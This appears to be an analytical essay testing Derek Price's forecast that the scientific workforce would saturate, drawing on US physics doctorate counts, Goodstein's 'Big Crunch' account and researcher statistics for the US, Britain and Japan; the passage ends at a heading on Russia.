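Price's breakdown dates fall close to the curve's halfway point. "Breakdown" is a strong word for it, since the workforce is still growing at half its old rate and countries add more scientists each year than at any other time. The curve then takes another three decades or more to reach 90% of its ceiling, so a country whose scientific workforce was still growing in 2000 could be following Price's curve exactly.

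The rule's independence from the ceiling is also of limited use, because applying the rule requires knowing when the workforce passed 10% of its ceiling, and anyone who knows that also knows the ceiling. The leading countries would end up with ten times as many scientists as they had in 1950 if they were at 10% of their ceiling that year, and four times as many if they were at 25%.

A limit does not guarantee a logistic curve either. Price took the curve from natural populations, such as fruit flies breeding in a bottle, but according to the review in The New York Review of Books, he also described two other ways that growth can behave near a limit. The quantity may swing wildly, as the output of minerals does when deposits run low. Or conditions may change and a new phase of growth may begin on top of the old one, as happened with the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages.

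Swings are plausible in science because training takes so long. Students who see plenty of jobs start degrees that they finish years later, when the jobs may be gone. Ecologists model such delays with a version of the logistic equation in which growth depends on how crowded the population was some years earlier. If a population would double every ten years without limits, a delay of more than about five years makes it overshoot its ceiling and swing around it before settling. With a delay of more than about 23 years, it never settles. A doctorate and the years of study before it take well over five years, which is long enough to produce an overshoot.

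Price was less certain that growth would level off smoothly than his timetable suggests. Pendlebury quotes a passage from the 1963 book where Price called it "just possible" that more than 250 years of growth had been a sort of adolescence, and that science was about to reach "adult stature" and stop growing.

### Saturation in some countries, growth in others

Price's forecast of saturation applied to the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, though many later accounts leave this out. In the same paper, he expected the growth of developing countries to keep science "on the world scale" doubling at its usual rate. He did not say when the world total would level off.

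The two halves of the forecast are compatible because countries start at different times. In the Chicago lecture, Price described new scientific countries as exploding into a vacuum. After a slow start, a country grows much faster than normal, then settles into the usual exponential growth. His example was Japan in the late nineteenth century, where the crucial stage came with a reform of the schools and a switch to teaching science in Japanese as well as in European languages. He called the leading nations "over-developed countries" and thought their problem would be the big problem of the coming generation.

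Price also expected the balance between countries to change. Scientific leadership had previously passed from one great country to another, but he thought that no country would now hold anything near an absolute majority of the world's science, and that the biggest scientific countries would make up a shrinking share of it. In the lecture, he compared the urgency of the choices ahead with the demands on economists during the Great Depression.

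For the world total to keep growing at its old rate, the newer scientific countries would have to grow very fast, at least at first. Suppose the saturating countries have 80% of the world's scientists and their growth has slowed to 2% a year. To keep the world total growing at 5%, the number of scientists in the other countries would have to grow by 17% a year, doubling in less than five years. After ten years these countries would have 40% of the world's scientists and would need to grow by only 9.5% a year. Price believed that new scientific countries grow unusually fast, which makes such growth less implausible, but he did not calculate the rates required.

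### Rescher and Jones

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, asked what a levelling-off would mean for discovery. He accepted that the money and people going into science could not keep growing exponentially, and he argued that important results become steadily more expensive because each new round of discovery needs more powerful instruments. In his account, the number of first-rate results grows only as the logarithm of the total scientific effort to date, so each tenfold increase in that total adds the same number.

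While effort doubles every fifteen years, cumulative effort grows tenfold every fifty, and major discoveries arrive at a steady pace. If yearly effort then stops growing, cumulative effort at that point equals about 22 years of work at the current level. Making it ten times larger takes another 195 years, and the next tenfold increase takes almost two thousand. Under this rule, science would never run out of first-rate results, but the number that once took fifty years to produce would take centuries. Rescher therefore expected science to slow down but not end.

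The conclusion depends heavily on the logarithmic rule. Under Price's square-root rule, the same freeze would slow discovery much less. Doubling the number of good results would still require four times the cumulative effort, but that would take only about 65 years. It is hard to choose between the two rules from history, because the count of first-rate discoveries depends on who draws up the list, and historians may well pick a similar number of highlights for each period however much happened in it.

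The economist Charles Jones reached the problem from the opposite direction, starting with economic growth. His models treat growth in living standards as the result of new ideas, which become harder to find as more of them accumulate. In a simple form,

g = θR / A^β

where A is the stock of ideas, g its yearly growth rate, R the number of researchers, θ a constant and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A grows at a steady rate g, then R must grow at a rate of β × g just to keep g where it is. The number of researchers equals the workforce multiplied by research intensity, the share of the workforce that does research. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two. But research intensity is a share, and it cannot exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the workforce, and ideas and incomes grow more slowly as a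 result.

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones estimated that rising education and research intensity accounted for about 80% of recent American growth, and growth in the world's population for less than 20%. Like research intensity, education cannot rise forever, since people cannot spend ever more of their lives in school. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones attributed roughly 0.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person to rising research intensity, and only about 0.3 points to population growth. If every source of growth that must eventually level off did so, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year.

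Jones did not say when growth would level off. He thought it could slow markedly, but he also saw a good deal of room left. China and India had long been too poor to train many of their most talented people, and barriers had kept many women from becoming inventors. He thought AI might eventually assist researchers or even replace them, in which case the number of people would no longer limit the amount of research.

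Unlike Price's logistic curve, which flattens at a fixed number of scientists, his limit on research intensity lets that number keep rising as long as the workforce does. If research intensity settled at 2% in a country whose workforce grew by 1% a year, the number of scientists would still double every seventy years. If the workforce stopped growing, so would the number of scientists.

### When, and at what level

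Scientists cannot make up more than 100% of the workforce, so their number cannot grow faster than the workforce forever. This limit alone implies only that the growth Price described would have to end within about 85 to 170 years in a country like the United States of 1963. Predicting an earlier end requires an estimate of the maximum share scientists could reach, and Price based his estimates on a cost rule with a short record and on a slowdown that had only just begun.

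A comment on the forum discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves* describes a common mistake. People who know that growth must end tend to draw an S-curve with the present at its middle. Their forecast is badly wrong if growth is only 1% of the way to its ceiling. A workforce at the midpoint can only double once more, but one at 1% of its ceiling can still grow a hundredfold. It would take 6.6 doubling times at its current rate to reach the midpoint, which for science is 66 to 100 years. The commenter thinks it better to say that growth will stop at an unknown time. The discussion includes the objection that people who ignore the end of growth are overconfident too.

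Price placed the leading countries partway up the curve because he believed that their growth had been falling further behind its old path since about 1950, although recovery from the war had hidden this at first. But the gap his theory predicts for 1965 is small. A workforce that passed 10% of its ceiling in 1950 would be 15% smaller in 1965 than one that had kept doubling every ten years from the same starting point. With a fifteen-year doubling time, the gap would be only 9%.

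A gap that small has other possible explanations. If a country's scientific workforce had started doubling every twelve years after 1950 instead of every ten, with no ceiling, it would have been 16% below the ten-year trend in 1965. Price could not have told this country apart from the one approaching a ceiling. By 1995, the country with a ceiling would have had about seven times as many scientists as in 1950, and the one without would have had more than thirteen times as many.

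## American physics doctorates before and after 1970

Price expected growth in the leading countries to break down between 1980 and 1995. Growth in American physics stopped earlier, and much more sharply than it would on a logistic curve. In a 1994 talk built around this case, the physicist Goodstein plotted the number of physics doctorates American universities award each year on the same scale as Price's journal curve. The first came soon after the Civil War, and the annual number reached about 10 in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. Then the growth "stopped cold", and the number had oscillated around 1,000 ever since. He called this the Big Crunch, the cosmologists' name for the collapse of a universe that has stopped expanding.

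### How far physics fell behind its old curve

Goodstein said that the curve extrapolated to about 10,000 doctorates a year by the time of his talk, and to a million a year in 2050. His own figures give later dates. Output grew a hundredfold in the 70 years from 1900 to 1970, which is tenfold every 35 years, so the doubling time is

70 / log₂ 100 ≈ 10.5 years

At that pace, universities would have awarded about 4,850 physics doctorates in 1994, 10,000 in 2005 and a million in 2075. They actually awarded 1,548 in 1994, about a third of the projected number. Goodstein's figure of 10,000 makes the gap look twice as large.

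The old curve is uncertain. The historian of physics David Kaiser (2012) calculates in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the yearly number of physics doctorates doubled every thirteen years on average between 1890 and 1941, and every eighteen years in the 1930s. The early numbers are so small that rounding them greatly changes the estimated doubling time. According to Hecht, in *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the war. If they awarded 17 in 1900, the doubling time was thirteen years, and if they awarded 10, it was about ten years. With a thirteen-year doubling time, the yearly number would have reached 10,000 only around 2020.

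The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, collects official counts for the years after 1966, and its statistics office, NCSES, publishes the later ones. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), an umbrella body for physics societies, surveys departments separately. The table combines NSF's *Physics degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, and the latest AIP figure, from *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025* (Mulvey, 2026). The third column shows what the numbers would be if growth had continued at its 1900 to 1970 rate, tenfold every 35 years.

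| Year | Physics doctorates | At the old rate of growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1940 | about 150 | 140 | Hecht |
| 1960 | about 500 | 520 | Hecht |
| 1971 | 1,625 | 1,070 | NSF |
| 1980 | 862 | 1,930 | NSF |
| 1994 | 1,548 | 4,850 | NSF |
| 2003 | 1,081 | 8,800 | NSF |
| 2009 | 1,630 | 13,000 | NCSES |
| 2019 | 2,006 | 25,000 | NCSES |
| 2025 | 2,067 | 37,000 | Mulvey |

Goodstein's description was reasonable when he gave it. From 1971 to 1994 the yearly number of doctorates averaged about 1,170, although it ranged from 862 to 1,625. *Nature* reprinted the series in *Expansion, and contraction* (2007), still saying that the total had fluctuated around 1,000 since 1970. By then that description was becoming outdated. The count had reached 1,365 in 2006, and by 2009 it was back at its 1971 level. From 2015 to 2025 the AIP counts average about 1,900, and the 2,067 doctorates of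 2024–25 are the most the AIP has recorded.

The description "flat since 1970" no longer holds, but the old growth rate has not returned. Estimates of growth since then depend heavily on the starting year. Output has grown by 27% in the 54 years since 1971, the peak of a boom, but has more than doubled since 1980, the bottom of a slump. A fairer starting point is 1960, when output lay almost exactly on the old growth curve. Since then it has doubled about every 32 years, a third of the old pace.

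Small differences between these counts mean little. The Education Department's *Degrees in chemistry, geology and earth science, and physics conferred* (NCES, 2017) lists 1,482 physics doctorates for 1970–71, 9% fewer than NSF does. The federal count also fell from 2,006 in 2019 to 1,794 in 2024, but the statisticians changed their classification of fields in 2021, which probably accounts for most of the apparent fall. Over the same five years, the separate count for astronomy and astrophysics rose from 361 to 576, and the total for the two fields barely changed, from 2,367 to 2,370.

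Physics was also an extreme case within American science. *US doctorates by field*, a copy of NSF's survey data, combines physics and astronomy and covers every year from 1958 to 2018. The two fields produced 1,738 doctorates in 1971 and did not pass that number until 2007. From 1971 to 2018 their output rose by 35%, while doctorates in all of science and engineering more than doubled, from 19,869 to 42,227.

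### Foreign students

Goodstein said that the number of the best American students going to graduate school began to decline in about 1970, and that foreign students took their places almost unnoticed, which kept the total from falling further. Foreign students also account for much of the later swings. Todaro, writing for the American Physical Society in 2001, attributed the surge in physics doctorates between 1991 and 1994 to a temporary change in American immigration rules. NSF traced about half of the fall between 1994 and 2000 to citizens of China, whose share of physics doctorates dropped from 19% to 9%.

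The yearly number of physics doctorates fell by 293 between 1995 and 2004, and male US citizens accounted for 236 of that decline (NSF 2005).

Non-US citizens earned 45% of the physics doctorates in 2024–25, so the number of doctorates depends partly on visa policy. Mulvey counted 3,364 first-year graduate students in fall 2025, 7% fewer than a year before. APS News (2026) reported an early estimate of this decline alongside the government's revocation of more than 8,000 student visas, a proposed four-year limit on student stays and a $100,000 fee on some work visas. One year's drop does not establish the cause. Most of these students will finish in the early 2030s, so the 2025 record does not show how the drop will affect the number of doctorates.

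### Fifteen doctorates for one chair

Goodstein's explanation for the Crunch starts with professors training their own successors. He said the average professor at an American research university turns out about 15 doctorates in a career. If the number of professors is constant, only one of the 15 can become a professor at such a university. In his view, the American doctorate is basically training to become a research professor, so the other 14 have trained for a job that does not exist.

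The same argument can be worked out for a growing profession. Suppose that a professor's students finish their doctorates, on average, twenty years after the professor did. If the number of professors doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(20/D) in those twenty years, so each professor needs roughly that many successors:

successors per professor ≈ 2^(20/D)

With D = 10.5 years, the doubling time of Goodstein's curve, 3.7 of every fifteen doctorates could have become professors. The other eleven or so would have had to work elsewhere even in the era of steady exponential growth, if professors trained as many students then. Had professorships doubled every six years, as the yearly number of physics doctorates did during the 1960s, ten of the fifteen could have become professors. Growth in the 1960s was exceptional, so students who judged their prospects by that decade were badly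 misled.

The argument explains why slower growth leaves a university system with far more graduates than academic posts. It does not explain why growth slowed in 1970, since the ratio of fifteen to one would have caused the same surplus whenever growth slowed. Not all physicists need professorships, and Goodstein himself listed the corporate and national laboratories that hired them in the 1950s and 1960s. Those employers also had to cut back for the yearly number of doctorates to fall as it did.

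Goodstein also conceded that American science as a whole had kept growing. Between 1970 and 1994 federal research funding doubled after inflation and so, "by no coincidence at all", did the number of academic researchers, which grew by about 3% a year. The number of researchers can grow at this rate even if the same number enter each year, and outside physics the number entering was also growing. The number of new physics doctorates stopped growing around 1970. Goodstein was more careful about this in his earlier article, *Scientific Elites and Scientific Illiterates* (1993), where he placed only the beginning of the end around 1970, "in the United States at least", and expected a whimper instead of a Big Crunch.

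He also exaggerates the break by comparing the million journals that Price's curve predicts for 2000 with the 40,000 that existed in the 1990s. The curve includes journals that have closed. Only about a third of the million, or 330,000, would still be publishing, but even that is about eight times the actual number.

### The boom

The annual number of American physics doctorates grew unevenly between 1940 and 1960, though it was close to Goodstein's exponential curve in both of those years. Goodstein described the growth of 1950 to 1970 as a "seamless continuation" of a century of exponential growth. Output fell steeply during the war. According to Kaiser, it then doubled every 1.7 years from 1945 to 1951, faster than in any other field. Part of this growth made up for the wartime decline. Output stayed at 500 to 600 a year through the 1950s, then roughly tripled from 1960 to 1970.

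Each of these phases followed government funding, most of it military. Hecht reports that military support for university physics, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of 20 to 25 between 1938 and 1953. It made up 96% of all funds for academic physics research by 1949 and 98% by 1954, according to the historian Paul Forman's figures, cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020). Research contracts paid for students directly. The US Army's $250,000 a year to the Radiation Laboratory at Columbia University supported a staff of 20 and nearly as many graduate students. When President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, the number of doctorates stopped rising.

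The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year later. The act funded about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities awarded 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates grew from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

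Kaiser argues that much of the demand behind this expansion rested on a misread statistic. Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, had compared Soviet and American degrees and found that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many people a year in science and engineering. DeWitt warned at length that many of the Soviet students took their courses by post and that the degrees were not equivalent. Newspapers, officials and physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health taken together. When science and mathematics were counted instead of agriculture and health, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten, and in physics alone the United States was ahead by two to one.

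Comparisons with other countries show how much of the boom came from American policy. Britain and Canada had similar universities and had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb, and their physics doctorates also grew very fast right after the war. But in the decade after Sputnik, physics doctorates in Britain grew at the same rate as doctorates overall, and in Canada they grew more slowly than doctorates in other fields. Only the Soviet Union, the United States' rival in the arms race, had a pattern like the American one.

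### The bust

Funding became less certain in the second half of the 1960s. Pentagon auditors doubted that basic research at universities repaid its cost, and students protesting against the Vietnam War targeted physics laboratories for their military links. Hecht reports that spending on new research buildings stopped in early 1967, and that in 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military application, though it later eased the rule. The government also ended draft exemptions for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later. Cuts in defence and education budgets followed in the early 1970s.

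The job market for physicists collapsed before the number of physics doctorates fell. The AIP ran a placement service for physicists, and into the mid-1960s it had more employers than applicants. In 1968 applicants outnumbered jobs by nearly four to one, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The yearly number of doctorates kept rising for three years after the market turned, because the people receiving them had started their studies when jobs were plentiful. It peaked in 1971 and fell by 47% over the next nine years. Doctorates in all fields together fell by only 8% from their peak, though they fell by 42% in mathematics, 31% in chemistry and 30% in engineering.

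Forecasters had expected a shortage of physicists. In 1964 the American Institute of Physics estimated that the country had 17,300 trained physicists for some 29,000 physics jobs in 1960, and projected that the gap would reach 20,000 by 1970. By then, jobs were scarce instead. Economists have since modelled such swings with the cobweb model, in which wages and student numbers overshoot in turn because training takes time. Kaiser quotes a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government, as concluding that no such model had produced accurate forecasts for scientists and engineers.

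He prefers to compare the boom with a speculative bubble in housing or shares, in which enthusiasm feeds on itself until prices collapse. Unlike Price's logistic curve, a bubble falls as steeply as it rose. The bubble is clearly the better description of the years from 1960 to 1980. But physics kept part of its gains, since the 862 doctorates of 1980 were far more than the 500 or so of 1960, and output later recovered. Over the whole record, output looks more like a slowly rising level with large swings around it.

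### Talent, demand or money

Employers had twenty applicants for each physics job in 1970, whereas a shortage of talented people would have left vacancies unfilled. There were also plenty of students to recruit, since American universities awarded 5,076 bachelor's degrees in physics in 1971, more than three for every doctorate. With some 200 million people and 1,625 new physicists a year, the United States was nowhere near a limit imposed on science by the size of the human race, which is how Goodstein explains the end of growth in the 1993 version of his argument.

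Demand and funding are harder to separate, because the same government paid for the research and wanted the physicists. The country could clearly afford them, since federal research funding later doubled, but physics became a lower priority in the budget, and the number of jobs fell. Congress can raise or lower this kind of ceiling within a few years, so it gives no basis for a logistic curve with a fixed K. Price predicted that money would be among the things to run short, and American physics supports him on that point. His timetable fits much less well, because a slowdown that should have taken decades happened within about three years.

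The boom and bust also made it possible to test his claim that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the number of scientists overall. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted the new assistant professors appointed each year from 1963 to 1975 in American physics departments that award doctorates. These cohorts grew sharply in the early 1960s and then shrank sharply. For each cohort, they calculated the share of members with published work that was cited at least once in the first three years after appointment.

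Under Price's square-root rule, the share of good physicists should halve in a cohort four times as large, and recover as the cohorts shrink. Cole and Meyer found that the share stayed roughly constant whether cohorts were growing or shrinking. They concluded that the number of scientists able to advance knowledge through their publications rises in proportion to the number who enter the field.

One citation in three years is a low standard, though. Price was mainly interested in a small elite, and the share of physicists who meet a low standard can stay constant while the share who meet a high one falls. Departments could also be much more selective after 1970, when there were so many applicants per job, and the share of cited physicists should have risen for that reason alone. It did not, which suggests that the test was too coarse to detect differences in quality or that departments could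 not predict who would do well. The study also leaves out the many physicists who went into industry or government.

It is still good evidence that the expansion of the 1960s did not exhaust the supply of competent academic physicists. If the number of contributors is proportional to the number of entrants, and this holds for new doctorates as well as for new professors, the 47% fall in doctorates also reduced the number of new contributors by 47%. Under Price's rule, the reduction would have been only 27%.

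## The research workforces of the early leaders since 1970

Price forecast early saturation in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe, and fast growth in newcomers, for which his model was Japan. Since then, researcher numbers have kept growing in the United States and Britain, though mostly more slowly than before 1960. They have barely changed in Japan since 2007, and in Russia they have shrunk by more than a third.

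### Four countries in one table

*Indicators of S&T in selected countries* (2024), compiled by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), lists the OECD's annual full-time-equivalent (FTE) counts, which start in 1981 for the United States and Britain and in 1994 for Russia. For the 1970s, the evidence is limited to Goodstein's report that the number of American academic researchers doubled from about 100,000 in 1970 to 200,000 two decades later.

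Two sets of Japanese numbers in the table are calculated from published shares. CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, a summary of UNESCO figures, puts the world total at 7.8 million researchers in 2013, 21% more than in 2007, and Japan's share at 10.7% in 2007 and 8.5% in 2013. Multiplying the world totals by these shares produces Japan's FTE numbers for those years. The same method gives Russia 445,000 researchers in 2013, close to the OECD's 441,000. The Japanese headcounts are the number of women researchers in MEXT's *R&D personnel* (2024) divided by their share of the total. The numbers per thousand workers come from the same publication and are for the latest year only.

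| Country | Year | Researchers | Doubling time since previous date | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FTE) | 1981 | 532,000 | | 2.3 | |
| | 1990 | 737,000 | 19 years | 2.9 | |
| | 2000 | 977,000 | 25 years | 3.5 | |
| | 2010 | 1,100,000 | 58 years | 3.5 | |
| | 2020 | 1,493,000 | 23 years | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| Britain (FTE) | 1981 | 127,000 | | 2.3 | |
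| | 1990 | 133,000 | 135 years | 2.3 | |
| | 2000 | 171,000 | 28 years | 2.9 | |
| | 2010 | 257,000 | 17 years | 4.1 | |
| | 2017 | 296,000 | 34 years | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Russia (FTE) | 1994 | 622,000 | | 4.2 | |
| | 2000 | 506,000 | halving in 20 years | 3.5 | |
| | 2010 | 442,000 | halving in 51 years | 3.1 | |
| | 2020 | 397,000 | halving in 65 years | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Japan (FTE) | 2007 | about 690,000 | | | |
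| | 2013 | about 663,000 | none (slight fall) | | |
| | 2022 | 705,000 | about 100 years | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Japan (headcount) | 1993 | about 650,000 | | | |
| | 2003 | about 795,000 | 35 years | | |
| | 2013 | about 890,000 | 62 years | | |
| | 2023 | about 1,000,000 | 59 years | | |

### The United States slows down, then speeds up

If the American research workforce had kept doubling every ten to fifteen years, it would have grown between sixfold and fifteenfold from 1981 to 2020. It actually grew 2.8-fold, doubling about every 26 years. Price's logistic curve predicts a slowdown of roughly this size. If the country passed 10% of its ceiling in 1950, as his timetable suggests, the curve predicts 1.9-fold growth over those 39 years for an unconstrained doubling time of ten years, and 2.3-fold for one of fifteen.

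The American research workforce has not followed the shape of a logistic curve, however, because the growth rate on such a curve can only fall. American growth fell from 3.6% a year in the 1980s to 2.8% in the 1990s and 1.2% in the 2000s, so a writer in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that saturation had arrived. But growth recovered to 3.1% a year in the 2010s, whereas the two logistic curves give about 0.6% and 1.4% for that decade.

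Some of that recovery may be statistical. CEIC's *United States Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, a data vendor's copy of the OECD's notes, explains that the American total was an OECD estimate up to 2019 because official figures for some employers were missing. Full reporting resumed with the data for 2020. The estimates also change after publication. MEXT's *R&D personnel* (2023) put the number of American researchers in 2019 at 1,586,000, but a year later the ministry's figure for 2019 was 1,436,000, which is 150,000 lower.

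The growth of the 1980s is better supported, because a separate count agrees with it. National Science Foundation figures printed with Goodstein's 1995 article show 448,600 scientists and engineers with doctorates in 1989, 43% more than in 1979. At that rate the number doubles in 19 years, the same doubling time as in the OECD series.

These decades also allow a test of Price's rule that the cost of research grows as the square of the number of scientists. NCSES reports that American R&D spending, after inflation, rose from $368 billion in 2000 to $680 billion in 2020, a factor of 1.85. The number of researchers rose by a factor of 1.53, so costs grew roughly as the 1.4th power of that number. Spending per researcher rose as the workforce grew, but much more slowly than Price's rule predicts, so a given budget can support more researchers than his rule allows.

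### Where the American growth came from

Most of the growth came from companies. According to MEXT's tables, American governments funded 48% of the country's R&D in 1981 and 21% in 2020. Over the same period, publicly funded R&D fell from 1.08% of gross domestic product (GDP) to 0.74%, while R&D funded by others, mainly companies, rose from about 1.2% to 2.7%. Price had worried about growth in public spending, which did stop rising as a share of the economy, but he did not foresee how much private money would take its place. Companies now employ about 80% of American researchers and universities 12%.

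The business share of basic research funding also rose, from 19% in 2000 to 34% in 2024, while the federal share fell from 58% to 40%, according to NCSES. Business R&D has shifted toward software, which made up 42% of it in 2023, so part of the growth in American researchers may reflect a loose definition of research. NCSES also counts 37 million "STEM workers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), 26% of everyone employed, but that category includes nurses, carpenters and farm managers.

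Women entered research in growing numbers, which enlarged the pool of recruits even without population growth. They made up about a third of American researchers in 2015 and 39% of British ones in 2017. This source of growth has a limit. If the number of men stayed the same and women's share rose from a third to a half, the workforce would grow by a third, which is less than half a doubling.

Scientists born abroad are a larger reserve for any single country, because it can recruit people whose education other countries paid for. Gresser (2026), in *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year*, cites NSF figures that a quarter of American scientists, engineers and laboratory technicians were born abroad. The share is nearly 60% among mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers with doctorates. Immigration can increase the number of scientists in one country for decades,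 but it does not by itself increase the world total.

Goodstein also described postdoctoral posts, temporary research jobs for people who have just finished a doctorate, as a "holding tank" that delayed their confrontation with the job market for three to six years, sometimes longer. Keeping people in these posts longer raises the number of researchers only once. If 20,000 graduates a year stay four extra years before leaving research, the country gains 80,000 researchers within four years and none after that. Postdoctoral posts can therefore hide a stall in permanent jobs only for a few years.

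### Effective researchers

Discussions of the scientific workforce often cite an American series that grows much faster. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimate that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. At that rate it doubles every 16 years, almost Price's pace. They measure effort in "effective researchers", which they calculate by dividing the country's yearly spending on creating ideas by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If the country spends $500 billion and such a worker earns $100,000, it has five million effective researchers, however many people work in its laboratories.

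The measure suits their purpose, which was to find out how much research effort it takes to keep productivity growing. They found that the effort had to increase greatly to produce growth no faster than before. Dividing spending by a wage puts equipment, buildings and better-paid staff into a common unit. But the result would be misleading as a count of scientists, since a laboratory that buys a more expensive microscope gains effective researchers without hiring anyone. The spending total also comes from the national accounts and includes software, films and books as well as R&D.

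Much of the 4.3% average growth in American research effort also comes from the early decades. Using GDP per head in place of the wage gives a rough version of the calculation for recent decades. In MEXT's tables, American R&D spending grew tenfold between 1981 and 2020, before adjusting for inflation, while GDP per head grew 4.6-fold. Spending divided by income therefore grew about 2.2-fold, a doubling time of about 34 years, compared with 26 years for the number of actual researchers. A different wage series would change the exact figure, but this evidence suggests that American research effort has grown much more slowly since 1981 than the 4.3% average.

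### Britain and the steady state

From 1981 to 1994, Britain looked like the clearest case of saturation anywhere. Its number of researchers stayed between 127,000 and 137,000, and its R&D spending fell from 2.24% to 1.84% of GDP. In 1994 the physicist John Ziman, who had turned to studying science as an institution, published *Prometheus Bound*.

Ziman's argument starts from Price's conclusion. He thought that science had solved its organisational problems for three centuries by growing. There was enough new money to start a field without displacing an old one, and a department could appoint a young researcher without waiting for an older one to leave. Once the share of national income that a country will spend on science stops rising, governments have to choose between fields, so they ask for evidence of quality and usefulness. Universities respond with assessments, plans and managers,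 and scientists spend more of their time competing for grants. Ziman regarded this as a permanent change in how science works, one that would remain even if budgets recovered. He called the new condition a dynamic steady state because research continues to change, with each new line of work funded by closing another.

The number of openings for newcomers depends heavily on growth. If careers last forty years, new recruits each year make up about 5.5% of a profession that doubles every fifteen years, but 2.5% of one that has stopped growing. When growth stops, the chance of a post falls by more than half without anyone being dismissed. Young scientists will experience this as a crisis even though the size of the profession is stable.

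The British plateau ended soon after Ziman wrote. The number of researchers rose from 134,000 in 1994 to 254,000 in 2006, doubling about every 13 years, which is within Price's range for growth without limits. Industry did not simply take over, as it had in the United States. Universities employed 58% of British researchers in 2017, or about 171,000 full-time equivalents, more than the reported total for the whole country in 1994.

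The size of the rise is uncertain. The ministry notes that Britain's figure for 1983 leaves out universities and private research institutes, and the figures for neighbouring years are almost identical, so they may well have the same gap. The OECD also estimated the British numbers for 1999 to 2010. R&D spending per researcher fell from £102,000 in 1994 to £91,000 in 2006, even before adjusting for inflation, so either the count of researchers had widened or the surveys were missing a lot of the spending. Missing spending is probably at least part of the explanation, since measured spending jumped by 46% between 2013 and 2014, which only a change of method could produce.

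Even with generous corrections, Britain's research workforce was clearly larger in 2017 than at any time before 1994. Ziman's account fits public funding better than it fits the size of the workforce. Publicly funded R&D in Britain fell from 1.08% of GDP in 1981 to 0.60% in 1994 and 0.53% in 2010. The pressures he described, such as assessment and competition for grants, arise when the number of researchers grows faster than their funding, so these pressures can intensify while the profession expands.

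The research workforces of other European leaders did not saturate on Price's timetable either. France had 85,500 researchers in 1981 and 333,800 in 2021, a doubling time of 20 years. In the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004, the number of researchers grew at the same pace, more than doubling between 1995 and 2018.

### Japan's near-plateau

Japan's research workforce levelled off before those of the countries it was catching up with. Japan had only about 2% more full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers in 2022 than in 2007. Nippon.com's *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* gives a figure of 703,000, from a 2026 government report. Total R&D personnel also changed little, from 859,000 in 2003 to 875,000 in 2015, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018).

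Japan's headcount of researchers grew by about 14% between 2007 and 2023. Universities account for most of the gap between headcount and full-time equivalents. They had 342,000 researchers by headcount in 2023 but only about 138,000 in full-time equivalents, so the average university researcher spent about 40% of a working year on research. Officials set that percentage from surveys of how academics use their time and revise it every few years. CEIC's *Japan Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development* records that the 2008 revision lowered the university numbers and the 2013 and 2018 revisions raised them. Such revisions could easily produce the 2% change in full-time equivalents over fifteen years, so the safest conclusion is that total research time in Japan has been roughly constant while the number of researchers has slowly grown.

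Women accounted for about half of the increase in Japan's researcher headcount between 2013 and 2023. Their share of researchers rose from 8.3% in 1993 to 18.3% in 2023, still the lowest among the major research countries. If the number of men stayed constant and women reached parity, Japan would have 63% more researchers by headcount than it had in 2023.

Money does not seem to be holding Japan back. *研究者数 8年ぶりに減少 研究費総額は 3年連続増* (2024), a Japanese account of the government's yearly research survey, reports that research spending rose 6.5% in the 2023 fiscal year to a record 22 trillion yen, or 3.70% of GDP, while the number of researchers fell 0.3% to 907,400, the first fall in eight years. This official total lies between the other two because it counts company researchers by time and university researchers by head. Spending per researcher rose nearly 7% in a year. NISTEP's *科学技術指標2024*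 (2024), the yearly indicators report of a government policy institute, finds that Japan's research spending and researcher numbers have grown less than those of other major countries.

The number of people starting a doctorate in Japan fell from 18,232 in 2003 to 14,382 in 2022, then recovered slightly to 15,014 in 2023. Entrants who did not already have a job, mostly students continuing from a master's degree, fell by 39% over those twenty years, though an increase in people studying alongside their jobs made up part of the loss. This has had less effect on the total number of researchers than it might have, because only 18.5% of Japanese researchers hold a doctorate and companies recruit most of theirs without one. But as its young population shrinks, Japan has to attract a growing share of each class of graduates just to keep its laboratories staffed.

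Japan's present level of ten researchers per thousand workers does not appear to be a natural ceiling. South Korea had 16.7 per thousand in 2021, after its researcher numbers grew 4.7-fold in 26 years. DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* summarises a 2026 OECD comparison in which five countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Korea) have more than 2% of their workers in R&D. If the United States matched South Korea's share of researchers, it would have about 2.7 million, 82% more than in 2020.

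### Russia's contraction

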